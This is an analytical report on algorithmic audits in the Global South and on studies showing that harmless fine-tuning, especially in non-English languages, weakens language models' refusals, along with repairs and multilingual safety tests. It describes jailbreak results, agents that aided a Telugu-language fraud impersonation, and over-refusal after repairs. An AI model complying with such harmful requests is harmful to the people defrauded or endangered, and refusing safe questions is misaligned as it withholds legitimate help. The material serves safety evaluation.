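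Audit methods are free to use. GIZ has published the assessment guide it developed with Eticas, and the Inter-American Development Bank's *Algorithmic Audit for Decision-Making or Decision Support Systems* covers practical questions such as when to audit and who should see the results. Yet Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of working systems in ten years across the Global South, as they define it. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

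The count is hard to reproduce. Galdon Clavell and Magaard name six published audits that meet their strict definition. They also mention GobLab, a Chilean university laboratory that has published summaries of more than a dozen lighter assessments. Including those would bring the total to about twenty. Some of the 234 algorithms may no longer be in use, but even three times as many audits would leave most of the known systems unaudited.

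The comparison with richer countries is weaker. Britain has 524 firms that sell AI assurance, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not say how many audits those firms publish. Their figures show that very few audits reach the public in the South, but they do not establish that many more do in the North.

### An alert system for 3.9 million children

Between 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a national system in Latin America meant to identify children at risk. A confidentiality agreement prevents Galdon Clavell and Magaard from naming the country. The system scores 3.9 million children using 280 variables from seven government sources, including school and criminal records. Each month it suggests alerts for those in the top 5 percent, and childhood offices in pilot areas use the lists to decide whom to help first.

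The developers wanted to find children whose rights were in danger, but they needed something they could measure. They tried five substitutes and chose entry into a protection programme that separates a child from the family. They chose it because the model could predict it best, not because it was closest to what they meant by danger. Many children suffer serious abuse without ever entering such a programme, so the model is likely to miss the same children the authorities have always missed.

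The system's reported area under the ROC curve was 0.94. This is the probability that the system ranks a randomly chosen child who was separated above a randomly chosen child who was not. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The measure does not depend on how rare separation is or where the agency sets the threshold for an alert. At the threshold the agency used, the system detected 73 percent of the children who were separated.

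About 3 children in 1,000 enter such a programme. For every million children, this gives:

- Separated from their families: 1,000,000 × 0.003 = 3,000
- Flagged by the system: 1,000,000 × 0.05 = 50,000
- Separated and flagged: 3,000 × 0.73 = 2,190
- Share of alerts that are right: 2,190 ÷ 50,000 = about 4 percent

The 4 percent figure is calculated from numbers in Galdon Clavell and Magaard's paper, which does not state it directly. About 24 of every 25 flagged children were not separated, and the system missed 810 who were. The list is still much better than chance, since 50,000 children picked at random would include only 150 of the 3,000 who were separated. A caseworker could reasonably use it to decide whom to visit first, but an alert is very weak evidence against any particular family.

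Eticas found other faults. The developers had left 16- and 17-year-olds out of the training data, but the system scored them anyway. They had also left out indigenous status, yet indigenous children still received higher scores than others. Risk scores rose as parents' education and local incomes fell, which Galdon Clavell and Magaard take as confirmation that the model worked as a poverty detector. That pattern alone doesn't prove this, because poorer families may face more separations.

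The international institution that had funded the system prompted the audit and helped Eticas get broad access to the data. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. Eticas does not know whether anyone acted on its advice and assumes the system is still running.

### Robot Laura, by sex and age

The makers of Robot Laura, the Brazilian hospital system, volunteered for an audit in 2021, according to the Inter-American Development Bank, which commissioned Eticas to carry it out. The system uses a patient's last five sets of vital signs to estimate the risk of death, and each hospital's medical team sets the risk level that triggers an alert. Eticas analysed the records of 2,867 adults from a hospital in southern Brazil.

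The system flagged 31.2 percent of the men and 26.2 percent of the women. Of those flagged, 17.4 percent of the men and 12.3 percent of the women died. The system missed 5.1 percent of deaths among men and 5.9 percent among women. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe this as a deliberate choice to accept many false alarms to miss few deaths. The table uses figures from the Inter-American Development Bank's published audit, *Robô Laura* (2021).

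| Group | Patients | Deaths | Alerts | Alerts followed by death | Deaths missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women 18–39 | 217 | 12 | 28 | 11 (39%) | 1 (8.3%) |
| Men 18–39 | 143 | 20 | 28 | 19 (68%) | 1 (5.0%) |
| Women 40–59 | 606 | 52 | 114 | 48 (42%) | 4 (7.7%) |
| Men 40–59 | 396 | 60 | 102 | 58 (57%) | 2 (3.3%) |
| Women 60 and over | 698 | 122 | 256 | 116 (45%) | 6 (4.9%) |
| Men 60 and over | 807 | 155 | 290 | 146 (50%) | 9 (5.8%) |

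The auditors concluded that the system underestimates the risk for women aged 18 to 39 and advised hospitals to warn their staff. But this finding depends on one missed death out of 12, compared with one out of 20 among men of the same age. Such a small difference could easily be due to chance.

The auditors also cite the low share of correct alerts among younger women, but 17 of the 28 the system flagged survived, so if anything it overestimated their risk. Some of the 17 may have survived because staff responded to the alert.

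Readers can spot this weakness only because the bank published the tables. Nobody outside can check the child-welfare audit in the same way.

### Thirteen assessments and no reward

Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas and GIZ also assessed 13 systems in sub-Saharan Africa and Asia-Pacific, from landslide warnings in Rwanda to cashew disease detection in Ghana. Under GIZ's guide, assessors read the project's documents and hold a first call of 30 to 45 minutes to choose the main issues. About two weeks later, they discuss those issues for 90 minutes to two hours with the developers, outside experts and, ideally, some users. They then write a three-to-five-page report listing who should fix what, and by when.

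Most of the projects were at an early stage, when changes are easy to make. The makers of a Ugandan tool that estimates coffee harvests from photographs could still balance the numbers of men and women in their data and remove farmers' identities before publishing the data. Assessors advised a crop-mapping team in Telangana to make its survey questions consistent and to prepare its model for poor-quality photographs. The farm-advice platform in Kenya and Bihar had good checks on its sources, but no organised defence against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads.

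Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that the teams cooperated willingly but had nothing to gain from following the advice: no certificate, no advantage in public tenders and no better access to grants. BMZ Digital.Global's *Ethical crash test for AI?* compares such an assessment to a crash test for cars, but a carmaker can advertise a good result, and buyers look for it. At the February 2026 launch that Digital Watch recorded, Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant said of AI companies that "there is no penalty of not being safe".

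The 13 assessments are good evidence that small teams can take part in this kind of review, but weaker evidence that it makes products safer. Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not report how many recommendations the teams adopted or whether users benefited. GIZ also warns that smaller organisations may lack the resources to take part or to fix what the assessors find.

### How a funder's condition would work

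Galdon Clavell and Magaard want funders to make five commitments:

- Require independent evaluation from design through deployment, scaled to a system's power over people, and pay for it within the project's budget.
- Judge a system by what happens to the people it affects, with help from communities and local experts.
- Add AI risks to the checks they already make on applicants and projects.
- Settle publication in the contract, before there are any findings to suppress.
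- Pay for open tests that work with any company's model.

They leave the detailed procedure open. Suppose a foundation is considering a $1 million grant to a Ugandan non-profit for a chatbot that advises pregnant women. The condition could work like this:

1. The foundation announces the requirement in its call for applications and adds money for the audit to the grant, so that the non-profit does not have to cut its services to pay for it.
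2. The foundation sorts applications by risk. A tool that drafts office emails might need only a checklist, while this chatbot would need a full audit.
3. The contract gives the auditor access to the chatbot, its records and its staff, and sets a date for publishing the results.
4. An auditor whom the non-profit did not choose tests the chatbot in Luganda and English with local midwives, then checks after launch whether women with danger signs reached a clinic.
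5. The foundation holds back part of the grant until the non-profit has fixed any serious faults.
6. The auditor repeats the main tests when the non-profit changes the model.

Development banks already do something similar for other risks. The World Bank requires borrowers to meet ten environmental and social standards on investment projects it has financed since October 2018. Its *Environmental and Social Directive/Procedure for Investment Project Financing* sorts projects into four classes, from low to high risk. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that the framework does not mention AI, so the bank would have to extend it.

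About a dozen institutions provide most of the dedicated funding for AI in development, which Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate at $350 million to $600 million a year. They know of none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition. Setting aside 3 percent of this funding for audits would provide $10.5 million to $18 million a year. At a hypothetical price of $50,000 per audit, that would pay for 210 to 360 audits a year. They call their own projects inexpensive but publish no prices, so the actual number of audits could be much lower.

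A requirement also has to be enforced. New York City requires annual bias audits of hiring algorithms, but fewer than 5 percent of the employers covered have published one. Funders are better placed to enforce a requirement because they can stop paying. Compliance with rules on open access to research passed 80 percent once funders tied those rules to grant payments, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. However, grantees would have more reason to resist audits, because a critical audit could lose them their next grant, whereas posting a research paper has little downside.

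### What a public buyer could demand

Governments can put similar terms into their purchasing contracts. Public procurement in low- and middle-income countries averages 13 percent of GDP, or about $5.4 trillion a year, according to the Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services*. AI accounts for a small share of this, but the Center expects it to grow.

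A health ministry could state in its tender who will use the product, in which languages, and which errors it will not accept. Bidders would submit test results, and the ministry would have an independent team repeat the most important tests on the leading bids. It could then try the winner in a few clinics before paying for a national launch. The contract would require the supplier to report incidents, give auditors access and accept liability for specified failures. It could also let the ministry cancel if an update made the product worse.

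Two cases show why contracts should guarantee auditors access. Amnesty International tried to audit Telangana's Samagra Vedika, but the authorities denied it access to the system. In Buenos Aires, experts examined the facial recognition system only after civil society groups had gone to court. They found that its operators had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list of fugitives, although the law allowed them to search only for people on that list. An independent body with monthly access to the search records might have discovered this much sooner.

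Procurement rules work best when the supplier is at fault and the buyer wants a better product. But a government that misuses a system has little reason to invite auditors, so people need a court, a parliament or a data protection authority that can order an inspection.

Small countries could get better terms from large companies by negotiating jointly, as Vota argues in *Twenty Finance Ministers Have Leverage. One Does Not* (2026). They could also share an audit of a product they all wanted to buy, though each would still need tests in its own languages.

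### Where funders and buyers have tried it

*Brazil Tested EduTech AI in Schools Before Buying. Will Gates?* (Vota, 2026) describes how Brazilian officials tested Letrus, an AI tool that gives pupils feedback on their essays, before buying. They let economists choose at random which of 178 public schools would receive it. As with the tutoring trial in Sierra Leone, a buyer would still need a separate test for dangerous answers.

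The largest recent effort by funders is Evidence for AI in Health, a joint fund of Wellcome, the Gates Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Dementia Researcher's *Evidence for AI in health* puts the fund at $60 million over three years. The fund's *Request for Proposals* (2026) offers up to $1 million to study a tool in early use and up to $3 million to measure the effects of a mature one. The tools must help front-line health workers in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. An organisation registered and working in one of those regions must lead each study, and organisations based there must receive at least 80 percent of the money.

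The fund does not impose the condition that Galdon Clavell and Magaard want, because it pays teams that choose to apply and does not stop anyone from launching an untested product. Companies can apply to study their existing tools, so an evaluation may not be fully independent. The fund also excludes chatbots that patients use directly, where no health worker can catch a mistake.

Outside the Global South, Malta's digital innovation authority, the MDIA, has come closer to requiring audits, although its applicants assess themselves. At the start, they fill in a form, the *Ethical AI and Societal Wellbeing Assessment* (2026), explaining how they meet requirements on matters such as cybersecurity and legal responsibility. A year after the project ends, they must submit an updated report showing that they did what they promised.

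Other efforts are still plans. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI said in February 2026 that it would work on procurement guidelines over the following year. In August the Center for Global Development was starting a year of consultations on tools to help governments buy better AI. Vota (2026) argues in *Our Current Procurement Systems Buy Trucks, Not AI Software* that aid organisations lose control of AI systems when they buy them, and that almost nobody is trying to change this. Nobody has yet tested Galdon Clavell and Magaard's full proposal, so the case for it depends on older examples and on Eticas's own experience.

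### Eticas's interest in the outcome

Eticas has a commercial arm that sells audits and would gain customers if funders required them. Galdon Clavell is also president of an international association of algorithmic auditors. The paper discloses both facts. They are a reason to look closely at claims that depend on Eticas's word, though they don't make the paper's argument wrong.

Eticas carried out all three audits that the paper discusses in depth or draws on directly, and only the Robot Laura report is public. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that every system they examined had room for improvement. This is plausible, but an auditor who sells recommendations has a reason to find things to improve. An outside reviewer could test the claim by giving the same system to two auditors who did not know of each other and comparing their findings.

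The paper is unclear about whether the Robot Laura audit was independent. The text describes it as a second-party audit, which usually means that the auditor worked under contract with the audited organisation's cooperation. A table lists it as third-party, which usually means that the auditor had no such relationship. A funder's contract would have to define these terms, because otherwise a developer could hire a friendly assessor and call the result independent.

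### Whose priorities the conditions would serve

A donor that can demand an audit can also decide what the audit covers. A foundation in Seattle might care most about gender bias, while a health ministry in Kampala might worry more about wrong doses or the cost of keeping the service running. If the ministry needs the grant, it may have to accept the foundation's priorities. Supporters of local control would object that this only moves the power to define harm from AI companies to donors.

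Galdon Clavell and Magaard want the capacity to evaluate AI systems to stay in the regions where the systems run, so that funders do not impose "Northern terms under a new name". A donor could support this by requiring an independent, published audit and letting a local panel choose the auditor and the list of harms. Evidence for AI in Health's rules on regional leadership and spending are a step in this direction, although its three funders still choose the winners.

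Conditions on grants would also miss a great deal of AI development. Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that a small number of institutions fund most of the consequential AI in the Global South, directly or through governments, but this is doubtful for the larger economies. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion for 2024 to 2028, or $850 million a year, which is more than Galdon Clavell and Magaard's highest estimate for all dedicated development funding. Less than half of one percent of Brazil's plan goes to oversight.

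Public procurement rules could cover some of that spending, but neither those rules nor donors' conditions would apply to a purely private sale. If the Kampala company sold its chatbot to clinics that used no public or donor money, nobody would have to ask for an audit.

### Demand, authority or know-how

The Center for Global Development's *Cutting Through the Noise* gives a different diagnosis, that there is little agreement on what a good evaluation looks like. Its contributors, who include researchers, donors and people who build AI products, want funders to pay for shared standards, a services industry, open software and research. If the diagnosis is right, a sudden duty to audit would produce many weak reports, because organisations would hire whoever was available and auditors would check whatever was easiest.

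Some organisations also test voluntarily. Digital Green tested its own models in detail, and the Center for Global Development's *How Five Organizations Evaluate Their AI Tools* introduces case studies of others. So developers want to know whether their products work. Independent, published criticism is much rarer, and an audit requirement would make the most difference there.

Eticas's own cases suggest that demand is not enough either. A funder asked for the child-welfare audit, skilled people did the work and the data was available, but the public learned nothing for six years because the institutions involved controlled publication. Amnesty had skilled staff and a reason to examine Samagra Vedika but no right to see it. In both cases the evaluators lacked the authority to get access or to publish. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's proposed contract terms would supply some of that authority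 as well as demand, so if the terms worked, we still wouldn't know whether authority or demand had been missing.

Funders could separate the explanations with an experiment. They would divide similar projects at random into four groups. One would receive money for an independent audit and a duty to commission it. Another would have to give any qualified evaluator access and the right to publish, but would receive no money for an audit. A third group would get both, and the fourth would continue as before. The explanations predict different results:

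| Main obstacle | Money and a duty to audit | Access and the right to publish | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of demand | Many published audits | Few audits, because nobody pays | Little better than money and a duty alone |
| Lack of authority | Audits that stall or stay secret | More published audits by evaluators who already have funding | Many published audits |
| Lack of know-how | Audits of poor quality | Few audits, mostly poor | Many audits, still mostly poor |

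Reviewers who did not know each project's group would grade the audits and, a year later, check how many serious faults the developers had fixed. A funder that planned to phase in audit conditions could run much of this experiment at little extra cost by randomly choosing which projects got them first.

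## What local fine-tuning does to a model's safeguards

Experiments since 2023 show that training a safety-trained model on entirely harmless data can make it more willing to help with dangerous requests, sometimes only in certain languages. A team that adapts such a model therefore cannot assume that its safeguards remain intact, which makes audits more complicated. An auditor of the Kampala company's health chatbot cannot safely check only the medical advice and rely on the original maker's tests for other dangers, such as requests for help with violence or fraud.

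Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) brought the problem to wide attention with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small version of Meta's Llama 2, on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5. After one pass through one of these collections, Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst score rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama 2. OpenAI ran the GPT-3.5 training on its own servers, so using a hosted model did not avoid the problem.

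Qi and colleagues suggested that safeguards might weaken because new training overwrites the old safety training, or because training for helpfulness makes the model less likely to refuse. They concluded that a company fine-tuning a tutor for schoolchildren should invest as much in safety as the original model's maker. Few small teams could afford that, so it matters how much safety is lost and whether cheaper repairs work.

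### Nine languages and six small models

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the language of the training data matters. They used six open-weight models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters from Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. A Google model wrote 1,000 harmless training examples in English and translated them into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. The researchers trained each model on all nine languages separately, three times at each of two training lengths, which produced 324 fine-tuned models. The six originals and 27 models with other settings bring the total to 357.

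Each model received 440 harmful requests in English and, if it had been trained in another language, the same requests in that language. Native speakers corrected the translated requests. Software translated the non-English answers into English, and a judge model decided whether each answer complied. The table shows how often the smallest model in each family complied with the English requests.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After English data | After Portuguese data | After Hindi data |
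|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

Fine-tuning on the same harmless examples more than doubled one model's compliance with harmful requests but lowered Qwen's. The drop may not be an improvement, because Qwen also became less willing to answer harmless requests. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the training damaged the model in general.

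The larger Gemma model, with 4 billion parameters, shows why the language of the test matters. The version fine-tuned in English hardly changed in how often it complied with harmful English requests, and the other versions generally complied with fewer of them than the original model did. But compliance rose sharply when the researchers tested those other versions in the languages they were fine-tuned in. The Portuguese version complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as the original. Before fine-tuning, models usually complied less in other languages than in English, so a fourfold rise does not mean that the model helped with most requests.

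A team can't detect these changes with an ordinary quality test. In the smallest Gemma model, compliance rose with the score on a short general-knowledge test, but in the smallest Llama model it rose as the score fell.

The training settings were stronger than usual, which may have exaggerated the effect. With a gentler setting, fine-tuning on English data still raised the smallest Gemma model's compliance from 30.2 to 44.1 percent. The researchers also tested three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, using only English and Hindi. Compliance with English requests rose in the Llama model and fell in the Qwen models, much as it had in the smaller models. This test was too small to show how larger models behave in most languages.

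### A rise in Korean but not in English

In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, Cohere's multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 600 harmless instructions in each of English, Korean and Chinese. They did this three times, then sent each version 291 harmful requests in those languages and in Swahili. A guard model, Qwen3Guard, labelled the answers.

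On average, the share of Korean answers that the guard flagged rose from 5.2 to 17.9 percent. The English share rose from 6.9 to 7.8 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had predicted that the Korean share would rise more, and had registered the prediction before evaluating two of the three versions.

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe in a language that appears nowhere in the fine-tuning data. Training on English alone raised the rate of flagged Korean answers by 8 points. Poor Korean data doesn't seem to explain the problem. The researchers found faults in 7 of the 30 Korean examples they checked, but the guard flagged just as many Korean answers after they removed all the Korean examples.

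The rise might also have been a side effect of general damage, because the fine-tuned model's score for ordinary answers fell from 6.32 to 5.89 out of 7. To check, Nikkumbh and colleagues made random changes of the same size to the original model's weights, and found no rise in flagged answers. They also trained the model to summarise news. Its summaries improved, but flagged Korean answers still rose by 4.5 points and its general score fell again. Damage may play some part, but the size of the change to the weights does not explain the rise.

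### How much of the rise people confirmed

Guard models make mistakes, so the researchers had people read Korean answers without knowing whether the original or the fine-tuned model had written them. Three native speakers from outside the team each found more unsafe answers from the fine-tuned model. For the version they read, the guard model's labels showed a rise of 14.1 points in unsafe answers, while the readers' labels implied rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, or about 40 to 75 percent of the guard model's figure. One of the researchers also read answers from the same version and found more unsafe ones after fine-tuning, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

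Part of the gap may come from the guard reacting to the fine-tuned model's style, since the guard also flagged more of its Korean answers to harmless questions, by 5.5 percentage points. The results were less clear for a second model, IBM's Granite 4.1. The share of its Korean answers that were flagged rose from 19.2 to 40.3 percent, but only two of four readers detected a rise.

The guard was least reliable in Swahili. Nikkumbh and colleagues required it to agree with their own labels on at least 24 of 30 answers in each language. It met that bar in English and Chinese, just met it in Korean with exactly 24, and fell short in Swahili. No one on the team reads Swahili, so they labeled the Swahili answers from English translations. The share of Swahili answers the guard flagged barely rose after fine-tuning, from 6.2 to 6.5 percent. When the researchers took the answers it had passed, translated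 them into English and judged them again, the rate was 17.9 percent before fine-tuning and about 27 percent after. Nobody checked those translations, so this is only weak evidence that the guard missed a rise.

An unsafe answer does not always lead to harm, because the advice could be wrong, too vague to use, or easy to find elsewhere. Neither Hawkins and colleagues nor Nikkumbh and colleagues tested whether anyone could do more damage with the answers. Their rates measure how well a safeguard works, and how much a given rise matters could vary greatly with the type of request.

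### Why the same data pushes models in different directions

Hawkins and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the models. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, known as a hidden state. The researchers chose a layer about four-fifths of the way through each model and averaged its hidden states for 44 harmful prompts and for 44 harmless ones. The difference between the averages,

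v = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless),

roughly represents how the model tells the two kinds apart. They calculated v before and after fine-tuning, and compared the size of the shift with the change in compliance.

The smallest shifts were associated with the largest rises in compliance in both Llama models, but with more refusals in the larger Gemma and Qwen models. In all four, larger shifts were associated with behaviour closer to the original. English data usually caused the largest shift, yet often changed compliance least. The proposed explanation is that a small shift makes the model distinguish less clearly between harmful and harmless requests, and whether it then tends to comply or refuse depends on the type of model.

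This is still a hypothesis. The evidence is a correlation that does not hold for the smallest Gemma and Qwen models, although compliance changed greatly in both.

Nikkumbh and colleagues also altered a fine-tuned model's hidden states directly, pushing them back along a "refusal direction", a similar measure linked to whether a model refuses. On a sample of 80 requests, flagged Korean answers fell from 21.2 to 1.2 percent, but the model also refused a quarter of harmless requests. The direction clearly affects refusals, but fine-tuning had moved Korean and English prompts almost the same distance along it, so that movement cannot by itself explain why flagged answers rose only in Korean.

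### A small team that re-tests only in English

Suppose a five-person company fine-tunes Tiny Aya for a shopping assistant that serves customers in English, Korean, Chinese and Swahili. The model's results match the averages that Nikkumbh and colleagues found. The team has no time to prepare tests in four languages, so before the launch it sends the model the 291 harmful requests in English only. The guard flagged 20 answers from the original model and flags 23 from the fine-tuned one, so the team reasonably decides that nothing has changed.

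The table shows what it would have found in the other languages.

| Language | Flagged before | Flagged after | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20 | 23 | 71.1% | 65.8% |
| Korean | 15 | 52 | 59.8% | 49.5% |
| Chinese | 25 | 38 | 66.3% | 58.2% |
| Swahili | 18 | 19 | 50.9% | 41.6% |

The English test misses 37 additional flagged answers in Korean and 13 in Chinese. If people confirmed 40 to 75 percent of the Korean increase, as the outside readers did, 15 to 28 of those 37 answers would be real failures. The product would then be noticeably less safe for Korean customers than the team's test indicated.

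Refusals fell by about 5 points in the English test, a warning sign that might have led the team to look further if it had counted refusals as well as flagged answers. Testing in Swahili with the same guard would not have helped much, because the flagged count hardly changes and the guard is unreliable in Swahili.

Nikkumbh and colleagues advise teams to re-test in every language they serve, including any absent from the training data. They also recommend running the guard on harmless prompts, to see whether it reacts to a change in style, and having a native speaker read a sample of answers without knowing which model wrote them. They report that one reader marked 640 rows in under two hours, so a small team with a native speaker could do this last check.

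### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest repair is to add examples of refusals to the training data. Qi and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. Adding 500 safety examples to the Alpaca dataset lowered the share of worst-scoring answers from 31.8 to 19.7 percent, still far above the model's original 5.5 percent. Adding 1,000 brought no further improvement.

Nikkumbh and colleagues used far fewer examples. They collected 47 of Tiny Aya's own refusals in English, Korean and Chinese and mixed them into the 1,800 training examples, including each refusal either once or five times. They compared this with SafeGrad, a method that identifies and removes the part of each training update that would weaken refusals.

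All three repairs worked fairly well in Korean, but they can also make a model refuse legitimate questions, such as a farmer's question about how to kill rats in a grain store. This is called over-refusal. The researchers measured it with about 250 safe prompts per language, written to sound dangerous. The table averages the two training runs they used to compare the repairs.

| Version | Korean answers flagged | Safe English prompts refused | Safe Korean prompts refused | Safe Swahili prompts refused |
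|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.2% | 9.6% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 17.2% | 6.0% | 5.6% | 3.8% |
| SafeGrad | 8.9% | 9.8% | 7.2% | 6.0% |
| 47 refusals, one copy | 8.4% | 14.8% | 9.4% | 9.2% |
| 47 refusals, five copies | 6.2% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 7.8% |

Five copies brought the Korean rate almost back to its original level, but the model then refused 15 percent of the safe English prompts, compared with 9.6 percent originally. SafeGrad removed less of the Korean rise but left over-refusal close to its original rate. The stricter repair might be justified for a general public chatbot, while a health service might prefer SafeGrad because patients often have to ask about poisons, overdoses or injuries. Real users would probably be wrongly refused less often than in these tests, because most of their questions don't sound dangerous.

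Neither repair adds much training time. On a laptop, ordinary fine-tuning took about 78 minutes, compared with 88 for SafeGrad and 82 for the five-copy mixture. Finding suitable refusals and checking for over-refusal in each language would probably take a team much longer.

The repairs may be less effective than these results suggest. The requests paired with the 47 refusals came from the same collection as the test requests, though the two sets did not overlap. Both SafeGrad and the five-copy mixture also lowered the Korean rate on a second set of prompts, which makes it less likely that they work only on requests from that collection. But no person read the repaired models' answers, and the guard may be more likely to rate an answer as safe when it is worded as an explicit refusal.

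*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of safeguards during fine-tuning as forgetting. For fine-tuning on mathematics, code and other harmless data, it adapts methods from continual learning, which studies how a model can learn new tasks without losing old abilities.

### Safety training in African languages

A team working in Hausa or Luganda has much less evidence to go on. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found that researchers had reported but seldom evaluated safety losses from harmless fine-tuning in new languages, and that repair methods were poorly validated for African languages. Hawkins and colleagues included no African languages, and the only African language Nikkumbh and colleagues tested was Swahili.

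Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, tried to train a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests in Hausa. The original model appeared safe because its Hausa was too poor to help anyone. A model judge found none of its answers to 500 harmful requests unsafe, but rated 96.2 percent of them as low quality, and many merely repeated words from the question.

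The researchers then trained the model on 3,000 machine-translated refusals that people had corrected. Its Hausa improved, but the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 9.6 to 40.5 percent. Adding 7,000 uncorrected translations lowered that share to 24.5 percent, perhaps because they showed the model more varied language. A further stage of training rewarded the model for preferring a better answer to a worse one. This cut the share to 11 percent but made its Hausa nearly as poor as before, so no version was safe, helpful and fluent at once.

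These percentages depend on a single model judge that made obvious mistakes. For example, when someone asked about *dahu*, a Hausa food made from millet, one version replied that it was an animal care organisation, and the judge marked the answer as helpful.

In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that local adaptation can make a model safer. They used a language model, Grok 3, to write safe and unsafe prompts in English, then machine-translated them into ten African languages. Native speakers labelled the prompts as safe or unsafe and reviewed the translations. A language model then scored how well other models handled the risks, from 0 to 100. A Qwen model that other researchers had adapted to African languages scored 50.6 in those languages, while a general Qwen model of the same size scored 36.0. In English, the adapted model scored lower, at 70.0 against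 78.0, so an English-only test would have favoured the model that was less safe for African users. The two models may differ in more than their language training, so the comparison does not prove that adaptation caused the gap.

Azime and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models on their own safety examples. Training on plain pairs of prompts and good responses led both models to give fewer garbled replies and more proper refusals. Training them to label the type of risk before answering helped one model but made the other worse, even in English. A small team that uses someone else's fix therefore still needs to test it on its own model, in its own users' languages.

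## Whether safety tests work across languages and settings

A team that wants to test a chatbot in its users' language usually translates a test written elsewhere, often in English. The translated questions may no longer measure the danger they were meant to, and the people or models that score the answers may misjudge them. Recent tests ran into both problems, although safeguards in most languages were fairly close to the English standard.

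### Two chatbots in ten languages

The ten-language test of early 2025 was meant to build a shared and better way of testing, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Vij and colleagues took 699 English prompts from three existing collections, covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its instructions). The institutes translated them into nine languages, producing more than 6,000 new prompts, and put them to Mistral Large and Gemma 2. People then judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. Kenya's institute annotated the Kiswahili answers.

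On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 percent of the time and the other 73.7 percent (the report does not say which is which). Every language came within about 10 to 15 points of English. Mandarin and Japanese lagged slightly, as Kiswahili did, so a shortage of training data cannot be the whole explanation. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts.

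The two models differed by up to 31 points in Kiswahili, depending on the type of harm. A developer in Nairobi would therefore gain more from comparing models than from knowing how safe chatbots are on average in Kiswahili.

Both models also did worse on privacy in English than in other languages. One scored about 8 points lower in English than in its best language, and the other scored 14 points lower. The French institute found that both models did 6 to 8 points better in French than in English on one set of questions about private individuals, but 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaking. The average scores across all tests were only about one point apart in French and English, so a team looking only at the average would have missed both differences.

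Not every language was tested with the same prompts. The Cantonese test had 148 prompts on privacy and intellectual property, and the Farsi test had 248. Neither included jailbreaking, the hardest category, so a higher score in Cantonese than in Japanese would not show that the models were safer in Cantonese. With only 148 prompts, chance alone could also move a score of 85 percent by nearly six points in either direction.

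### Agents in nine languages

The later test of AI agents had much worse results. Seah and colleagues gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and the models passed 46 and 23 percent on average. English had a small overall lead, but only because of the stronger model. That model passed 51 percent of tasks in both French and Kiswahili.

These pass rates reflect both safety and competence. Some tasks required the agent to refuse, while others required it to complete a legitimate request, so an agent could also fail because it could not operate its tools. In Telugu, the stronger model partly carried out 36 percent of the fraud tasks, compared with 14 percent in English. A partly completed fraud counts as a failure, but it may do less harm than a completed one. The French institute concluded that evaluators should report results for each type of task separately.

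A few cases did show a clear gap in safeguards. Both models refused an English request to pose as customer service staff of Safaricom, the Kenyan telecoms company, to trick a customer, but complied when the request was in Telugu.

### How often model judges agree with people

Both tests used models as judges, and people checked their judgments. In the ten-language test, the judge disagreed with people on 18.9 percent of Japanese answers, 15.0 percent of Telugu answers and 10.6 percent of Mandarin answers. Disagreement was much more common in the agent test, for which the table gives figures from the better of its two judges.

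| Language | Chatbot answers | Agents: fraud | Agents: leaks of private information |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 8.3% | 10% | 20% |
| Korean | 6.7% | 9% | 25% |
| Hindi | Not tested | 27% | 25% |
| Kiswahili | 5% or less | 30% | 45% |

For agents tested in Telugu, both automatic judges disagreed with human annotators on 35 to 40 percent of tasks. Seah and colleagues ranked automatic scoring as least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, leaving out tasks that annotators could not assess. Australia's separate analysis of the Mandarin results found even higher disagreement, up to 65 percent for the weaker judge on leaks, partly because annotators had marked many tasks as impossible to assess. The ranking of languages therefore depends on how evaluators treat such tasks.

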